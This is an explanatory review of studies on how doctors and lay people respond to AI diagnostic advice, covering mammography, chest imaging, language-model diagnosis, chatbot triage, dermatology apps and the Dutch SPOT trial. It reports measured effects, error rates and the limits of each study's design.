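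Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. Each difference in the table combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, about 12 points of their 37-point difference would come from the help and about 25 from the harm.

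*Do as AI say* (2021) found that doctors' decisions on chest X-rays varied with the advice they received. It used only eight cases, so that enough doctors would finish, and the researchers caution that their sample leaned towards less experienced physicians. The study is therefore better evidence that advice sways doctors than that expertise fails to protect them from being swayed. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 other doctors, also on eight X-rays, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The doctors who were not radiologists benefited most from correct advice with annotations on the image. This result doesn't show whether they would also have followed an incorrect annotation.

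Averages for a profession can also hide large differences between individuals. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes an analysis in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. The researchers do not yet fully understand which differences between clinicians matter, according to Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently*. A hospital therefore may not be able to decide who should use an AI from job titles alone.

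The analysis reused data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. Their working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also reports that radiologists mistakenly treat their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence. For example, a fold of skin that looks like a collapsed lung on an X-ray may fool both the radiologist and the AI, and the radiologist then takes their agreement as confirmation. Radiologists who are expert at reading X-rays may not know when an AI is likely to share their mistakes.

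### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it, so it is the closest comparison to the written explanations in the 2026 study.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into those for three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

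Assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The flawed group received erroneous advice on only half of its cases, so if scores fell only on those cases, they fell by about 28 points.

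The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but the design can't establish that. Nobody worked without ChatGPT, and the doctors who received errors also didn't get three correct recommendations that the other group had. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would have had less help. The trial does show that doctors' performance still depended on the quality of the advice after a short course in AI literacy. It can't show how much worse the doctors who received errors did than they would have done alone, or whether more experienced doctors did better.

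AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues tested the effects of reader expertise and persuasive reasons together. Ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

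More expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). If less expert readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions, more expert readers would accept about 35%. But readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the model gave better reasons (odds ratio 1.71), which would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to about 63%. Better reasons also made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79).

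In one case, the model misdiagnosed a growth on the chest wall as synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and justified this with an accurate-sounding description of the scan. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. The model's description closely resembles the dermatologists' "high-quality" explanations of wrong skin diagnoses.

This experiment is the best support outside dermatology for the 2026 study's two main claims, that written reasons help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, and that expertise gives some protection. Its estimates also suggest that the protection is partial, because a more persuasive rationale could offset most of it. However, the experiment had only ten readers, so any comparison between levels of expertise depends on a few people.

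Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that written reasons helped experts considerably. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. As in the MIT study, participants typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

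| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists' answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (p = 0.150) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 (p = 0.446) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (p = 0.001) | 30% |

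The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

Radiologists scored 7.2 points higher when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). Part of that advantage may come from better diagnoses rather than the explanations, because GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason in steps. A radiologist who copied its answers would have gained 5 points from that case. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

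In the last column of the table, radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The correctness of the explanation also had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. In both respects they resemble the doctors in the 2026 study, whose accuracy on the AI's errors did not depend on the quality of the explanation. If step-by-step reasoning helped, it probably did so by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses more often.

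The results for lists of five suggest that showing alternatives may not reduce over-reliance. Radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses matched its wrong first choice far more often than those in the other groups matched a wrong single diagnosis. The first entry in a ranked list still serves as a recommendation, and the reasons given beside the other entries may make the ranking look more careful than it is. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the lists and in only four or five with the other outputs, and radiologists might have made some of those errors anyway.

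Expertise can also improve the information a model receives. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that Schramm and colleagues had people describe brain scans to a language model, which then suggested diagnoses. More experienced readers gained less accuracy from the model's help, but their descriptions led to more accurate suggestions.

### When experts reject correct advice

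Clinicians sometimes reject correct AI advice, and in several specialties this seems to be a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 participants from ten countries checked head scans from 50 patients for bleeding inside the skull. Participants reviewed every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, 75 were less expert doctors or trainees, and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

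Both groups had trouble knowing when to rely on the AI, and rejecting correct advice lowered their accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. This is partly because the AI was right 80% of the time, so each participant saw about 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones in a session. Rejecting a tenth of the correct predictions would therefore lower accuracy as much as accepting four-tenths of the wrong ones. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could easily become the larger source of error.

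The annotations reduced the rejection of correct advice, especially on harder cases with bleeding. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as with no AI, which would raise someone's accuracy from 80% to 88%. A mark on a scan shows a doctor where to look for blood, so the doctor can check much of the answer directly. Checking the answer is harder with a list of features that a melanoma shares with a harmless mole. Checking still takes time, and participants were not significantly faster with the annotations than without AI.

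*Calibrating Reliance* found a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals, who gained an average of only 2 points from AI advice across six kinds of diagnosis. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice hurt their results more. The participants answered before they saw the AI's diagnosis, which may have made them more attached to their first answers.

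Experts may be especially prone to rejecting correct AI suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the oesophagus that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis. In about 8%, a correct suggestion led them to fix an initial error. Non-experts were more likely than experts to make that correction, while experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's suggestion (p = 0.042 for both).

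A 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, suggests that such scepticism can be strong in daily practice. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. An AI can correct a radiologist's mistake only by disagreeing, so radiologists who act on this distrust will benefit very little from the tool. They may have good reason to distrust it, since fewer than one in five thought its rate of false alarms was acceptable.

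### Why the experiments disagree about experts

| Did experts resist wrong advice? | Experiment | Clinicians | AI advice that was right | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly | Song and colleagues, in AuntMinnie | 10 readers of chest scans | 76% or 27% | Experts accepted fewer wrong suggestions |
| Partly | Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 28 of 40, after 10 correct ones | The very experienced did best, but were right on fewer than half |
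| No | Tschandl and colleagues | 302, mostly dermatologists | Deliberately faulty in one test | Faulty AI misled experts too |
| Not reliably | Gaube and colleagues | 50 radiologists, 75 others | 80% | Both groups relied on the AI inappropriately |
| Unclear | Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 65% to 80% | Some would have made the same errors alone |
| Unclear | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 doctors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | No group worked without AI |
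| Unclear | The 2026 dermatology study | 153 primary care doctors | 79% | Few correct diagnoses to lose |
| Unclear | Chanda and colleagues (2025) | 76 dermatologists | 77% to 87% in testing | Main result combines right and wrong advice |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were 37 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The doctors in the 2026 study were not measurably less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. But those who saw only the prediction gained about 35 points less from wrong advice than from right advice. On that measure the two groups look much alike, although only one started from a very low accuracy.

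Dratsch, Tschandl and the team in Pakistan planted the AI errors in their experiments, so the errors could fall on cases that an expert would normally get right. A real classifier tends to fail on difficult or unusual images, which an expert may also get wrong without help. Planted errors are therefore a more sensitive test of whether people will abandon a correct answer, but they may exaggerate how often that happens in a clinic.

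The word "expert" also covers different kinds of knowledge. Primary care doctors know more about skin disease than the public but less than dermatologists, whereas a radiologist who has read mammograms for decades has practised the exact task in the experiment. Even so, the benefit of experience in the mammogram experiment appeared mainly in the most experienced group, which suggests that a medical degree or a few years in a specialty may not be enough to provide it.

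Finally, the experiments gave people different reasons to trust the AI. The radiologists who rated mammograms saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first error. The doctors in Groh's experiment, who rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, got feedback after every photograph. The mammogram experiment is closer in this respect to ordinary practice, where a doctor who uses a good AI may see hundreds of correct answers before a serious mistake and may not learn about the mistake for months.

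## Evidence on lay people and the tools they use

Someone who photographs a mole at home chooses the mole, the lighting and the app, and may never learn whether the answer was right. In the 2026 dermatology study, lay people judged photographs that researchers had chosen, with two possible answers and an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. Google and the University of Oxford have run larger experiments on tasks closer to what people do at home. Other researchers have measured how often current tools err, and a Dutch trial gave thousands of people a skin app and tracked their diagnoses for a year.

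### Google's experiment on naming a condition and choosing what to do

Sayres, Liu and their colleagues at Google recruited 2,345 US adults who had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year. Participants judged an average of five cases each. Lutton (2026) reports in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* that the cases came from 127 patients of an online dermatology service. Participants saw photographs and a short medical history, and had to imagine that the skin problem was their own.

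The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group looked for answers as they usually would, for example with a web search. Another used a prototype that analysed the photographs and displayed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook pictures and notes on symptoms and treatment. The last group used the same screen, but a panel of dermatologists chose the conditions. Comparing the last two groups shows how much better people would do if the AI made better suggestions.

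| | Usual search | AI's suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Named a correct condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Named a wrong condition | 33.4% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | No significant change | 63% |

The exact figures come from ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), and the third row is the first minus the second. The AI nearly tripled the share of correct names. It also led more people to give a name, so the share of wrong names rose by about 6 percentage points. With the dermatologists' suggestions, the share of wrong names was lower than with the usual search.

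Even then, people named a correct condition in just over a third of cases. They declined to name one in 38% of cases, and about four in ten of the conditions they did name were wrong. Despite their training, the doctors in the 2026 study also passed over many correct diagnoses shown on the screen.

The AI's suggestions did not significantly improve people's choice of what to do next, such as trying a home remedy or arranging an urgent appointment. In the AI group, 30% of choices were less urgent than a dermatologist would have advised, compared with 27% in the search group. Sayres and Liu suggest the information was too general. Dermatologists had written it for each condition, regardless of the severity of the case in the photograph, so someone with badly infected eczema would read the same text as someone with a mild patch.

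The lay people in the 2026 study only had to name the condition. Participants in Google's study became much better at naming conditions but only slightly better at deciding what to do, so an improvement in diagnosis may help patients less than it seems.

Google employees ran this test of Google's own prototype, and both Sayres and Liu own Google stock, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Use Betters Understanding of Skincare Issues* (2026). The disappointing result on next steps is easier to trust because it goes against Google's interest. The published averages combine cases where the AI's list was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how much a wrong list harmed people.

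The company had earlier worked with Stanford researchers and a Californian health plan to test an app on 110 people with skin problems. Using the app increased people's ability to name their condition by 260%, although most still could not name it correctly. They relied heavily on matching their skin to the textbook pictures. As a precaution, every participant saw a clinician immediately afterwards, so the researchers could not find out who would otherwise have chosen not to seek care.

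### The Oxford experiment with chatbots

In the Oxford experiment, people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than people without one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to work through as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five steps, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search.

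When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right step less than 44.2% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without an assigned chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the group without an assigned chatbot would. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right step, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

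The transcripts show that the models' accuracy was lost in their conversations with users. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more later.

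The larger loss came afterwards, when roughly half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so people could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

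Lay people in the dermatology study seem to have been somewhat better at this, perhaps because they had taken a short lesson and had only two answers to choose between. But the models in the Oxford study also gave people reasons to be confused. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

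Google's prototype helped people name conditions and the Oxford chatbots did not, probably because the two systems got their information differently. Google's prototype analysed a photograph and displayed named options beside pictures, so participants did not have to describe anything. The Oxford participants had to decide which symptoms to type. Someone who sends a chatbot a photograph of a mole does not have to describe how it looks, but only they can report that it has changed, and change is the strongest of the ABCDE signs.

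The Oxford team ran the experiment in 2024, and newer models may be better at getting missing information from users. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would improve results for real users. A test without people would not settle the question. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

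### How often current tools are wrong

Both experiments tested tools that researchers supplied. The risk to someone who downloads an app from an app store depends on how often that app is wrong, and error rates vary widely among apps.

A team led by Murad Alam at Northwestern University tested ten AI apps available in April 2026 on two photographs from each of 193 patients with at least one confirmed skin lesion. In *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1, Гоменюк (2026) writes that the apps' sensitivity for cancers and precancers ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and their specificity from 0% to about 80%. Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90%, but neither also had high specificity. For melanoma alone, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%.

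The two apps that caught every melanoma had a specificity of 15% or less, so they also flagged at least 85 of every 100 other lesions. If one lesion in 100 were a melanoma, an alarm from such an app would raise the probability of melanoma from 1% to about 1.2% at most. With a specificity of 0%, the app would flag every lesion, and an alarm would leave the probability at 1%.

Ten apps are a small part of the market. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports that European reviewers counted 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer this year, and that most dermatology apps lack clinical validation. Existing tests may overstate how well the apps perform. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a review of research up to April 2019, found nine small studies, in which clinicians, not users,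 chose the lesions and took the photographs.

SkinVision, which Dutch health insurers pay for, is one of the better-studied apps. A large independent study at Ghent University Hospital measured its sensitivity at 83%, according to SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent*. At that rate, the app would miss about one in six of the lesions it is meant to catch. The company calls the result solid and notes that the data are from 2021 to 2023.

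In the test by Lynch, a dermatologist, a small specialised network correctly diagnosed 62% of the 200 biopsied lesions, compared with 42% for the general chatbots GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Lynch trained the network, which uses a 2015 design, on 68,011 skin images in about twenty minutes. It had one advantage, because its training images came from the same international archive as the test images, although Lynch had removed the test patients' images from the training set.

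The specialised network was more accurate overall, but its mistakes on melanoma were more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra's. Of the 30 melanomas, GPT-6 Astra recognised only 8, but it called another 14 basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer that needs treatment. The network recognised 13 and called 14 either a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is a harmless warty growth. Someone who acted only on the first diagnosis would have dismissed 14 melanomas with the network and at most 8 with GPT-6 Astra. With only 30 melanomas, another sample could give a different result.

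Chatbots can also give dangerous reassurance. When Lynch asked whether someone with a melanoma on their ear could be safely discharged without treatment or follow-up, both chatbots said yes. GPT-6 Astra also reported 95% confidence when it mistook a melanoma with little pigment for a basal cell carcinoma, so its confidence figure would not have helped a user spot the error.

Anriot and colleagues compared AI models with doctors of different experience. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports that the test involved 652 physicians and 1,117 cases, chosen to include rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality. The doctors and the AI models worked separately and sorted the lesions into nine categories.

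| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, using magnified images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, also using ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

A beginner who always copied the better version of PanDerm would gain about 13 points, while an expert who did the same would lose 2. Deferring to the same AI answers can therefore help one user and hurt another.

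PanDerm alone scored 81% in the earlier experiment with seven lesion types, so harder cases and more categories probably lowered its score by several points. Its accuracy was lower when it also used ordinary photographs and patient details. The better version had a balanced accuracy of 82% and a specificity of 94% in telling malignant from benign lesions, which implies a sensitivity of about 70% (2 × 82 − 94). It raised few false alarms but missed about three in ten malignant lesions.

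### Why these scores don't show whether a tool would help

It is tempting to compare these figures with the break-even point of about 61% from the lay people's experiment and conclude that the chatbots would do harm and PanDerm would help. The comparison doesn't work, partly because accuracy depends on the mix of cases:

accuracy = share of cancers × sensitivity + share of harmless spots × specificity

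An app with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 40% is right 65% of the time if half the spots are cancers, as in the lay people's experiment. That is above the break-even point. If one spot in 100 is a cancer, the same app is right about 40% of the time, far below the break-even point.

The number of options also affects what a wrong answer means. For lay people in the 2026 study, a wrong answer always meant confusing a cancer with a harmless mole. With six or nine options, a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right action, as when GPT-6 Astra called a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma. Converting Lynch's 42% to the lay people's task would require counting only the moles and melanomas and checking whether the chatbot diagnosed each as something harmless or something dangerous.

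The pictures also differ, because Lynch and Anriot's team supplied magnified images that few people can take at home. Lynch's lesions were unusually hard to diagnose, so a chatbot might do better on the ordinary moles that people photograph, though it might do worse if the photographs are blurred or badly lit.

The break-even point is based on how people reacted to a single fixed diagnosis, whereas Google's prototype displayed several possibilities and a chatbot's user can ask follow-up questions. Researchers could test whether a particular app helps by giving it to one group of lay people but not another, and comparing the two groups' decisions about the same spots.

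### How many people ask AI, and what they do next

In an early 2026 poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% said they had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year (KFF, 2026). The margin of error was 3 points. Of all adults, 29% had asked about physical health, and 16% had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor. Neither Google's prototype nor the Oxford chatbots significantly improved a similar decision.

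Among those who had asked AI about physical health, 58% said they later saw a doctor or other health care provider. The rest were about 12% of all adults (42% of 29%), and the share was 21% among people aged 18 to 29. The poll can't show how many of them should have gone. Someone who asks about a mild rash and then waits for it to clear may have decided correctly, and might have done the same without AI.

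Of the people who had used AI for health, 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For these people, the alternative to asking an AI about a mole may be a web search or no opinion at all. An AI that is worse than a doctor could still help them if it is better than that alternative.

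Trust in AI health information depends heavily on whether people use AI and how the question is worded. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. But PBS describes a Gallup poll in which only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, while about a third distrusted it and another third did neither. If this last group had been forced to choose, many might have said they trusted it a fair amount, which could explain much of the difference between the two polls.

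KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these users, 69% were confident that they could tell whether health information from AI was true. The Oxford experiment gives little support for that confidence, since its participants did barely better than chance when choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

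These polls cover all kinds of health questions, and there is much less data on skin. In *Assessing the Public's Preferences and Outcomes in Using Online Resources*, a survey about managing skin conditions, only 13 of 317 respondents had used an AI tool for skin analysis. Many more may have shown a rash to a general chatbot, but the survey did not list that as a separate answer.

MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that Dutch researchers asked 50 patients who wanted to see their family doctor about a skin lesion whether they would still go if an app rated it low-risk. Half said they would stay at home. The researchers are now studying what people actually do. *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) also measured intentions. It suggests that having a dermatologist supervise an app could make people trust its advice more and be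 more willing to follow it, which could help or harm them depending on the advice.

### A year with a skin app

In 2019, a large Dutch insurer offered 2.2 million adults free access to a skin cancer app. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 people who used the app with those of 56,880 who did not. Users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancer, but also with a benign growth. People who are worried about their skin are more likely to download such an app, so the comparison can't show whether the app caused these differences.

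A randomised trial called SPOT avoided that problem. The team invited about 226,000 adults with one insurer, and just over 19,000 agreed to take part. One group got free access to SkinVision for 12 months. The other group did not, and the researchers told them to see their family doctor about any spot that worried them.

| After 12 months | With the app | Without the app | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
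| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Precancerous lesion | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Health care visit for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | < 0.001 |

The app did not measurably increase the number of cancers that doctors found. It led to more visits for harmless spots, with about one extra person making such a visit for every 77 who had access. But the trial can't rule out a benefit, because it recorded only 50 to 60 melanomas, too few to detect a sizeable difference. For all skin cancers, the p-value implies that the detection rate with the app was between roughly 0.1 percentage points lower and 0.9 points higher, and the upper end would be a substantial gain.

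The group without the app was also unusually alert to skin cancer. Over the year, 6.7% of the trial's participants were diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancer, compared with 2.4% of people who had not responded to the invitation. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suggested that joining a study about detecting skin cancer may have prompted people to get suspicious spots checked even without the app. An app might make more difference to people who rarely think about their skin, though they are less likely to use it.

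The extra visits contrast with the 2026 study, in which AI help reduced false alarms. The AI in that experiment may mostly have corrected suspicions people already had, whereas an app at home can prompt someone to examine a spot they would otherwise have ignored. The results are compatible, but fewer false alarms in an online experiment don't necessarily mean fewer unnecessary appointments.

SPOT counted diagnoses and visits, and its 12-month results do not show whether the app led to earlier treatment or fewer deaths. SkinVision funded the trial. In a second phase, both groups get the app for a year, and the researchers then follow them for two more. The app gives a low, medium or high risk rating, and dermatologists were available for support during the trial. No study appears to have followed lay people who received a chatbot's diagnosis of their skin, or a written explanation of one,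 to see what happened to their health.
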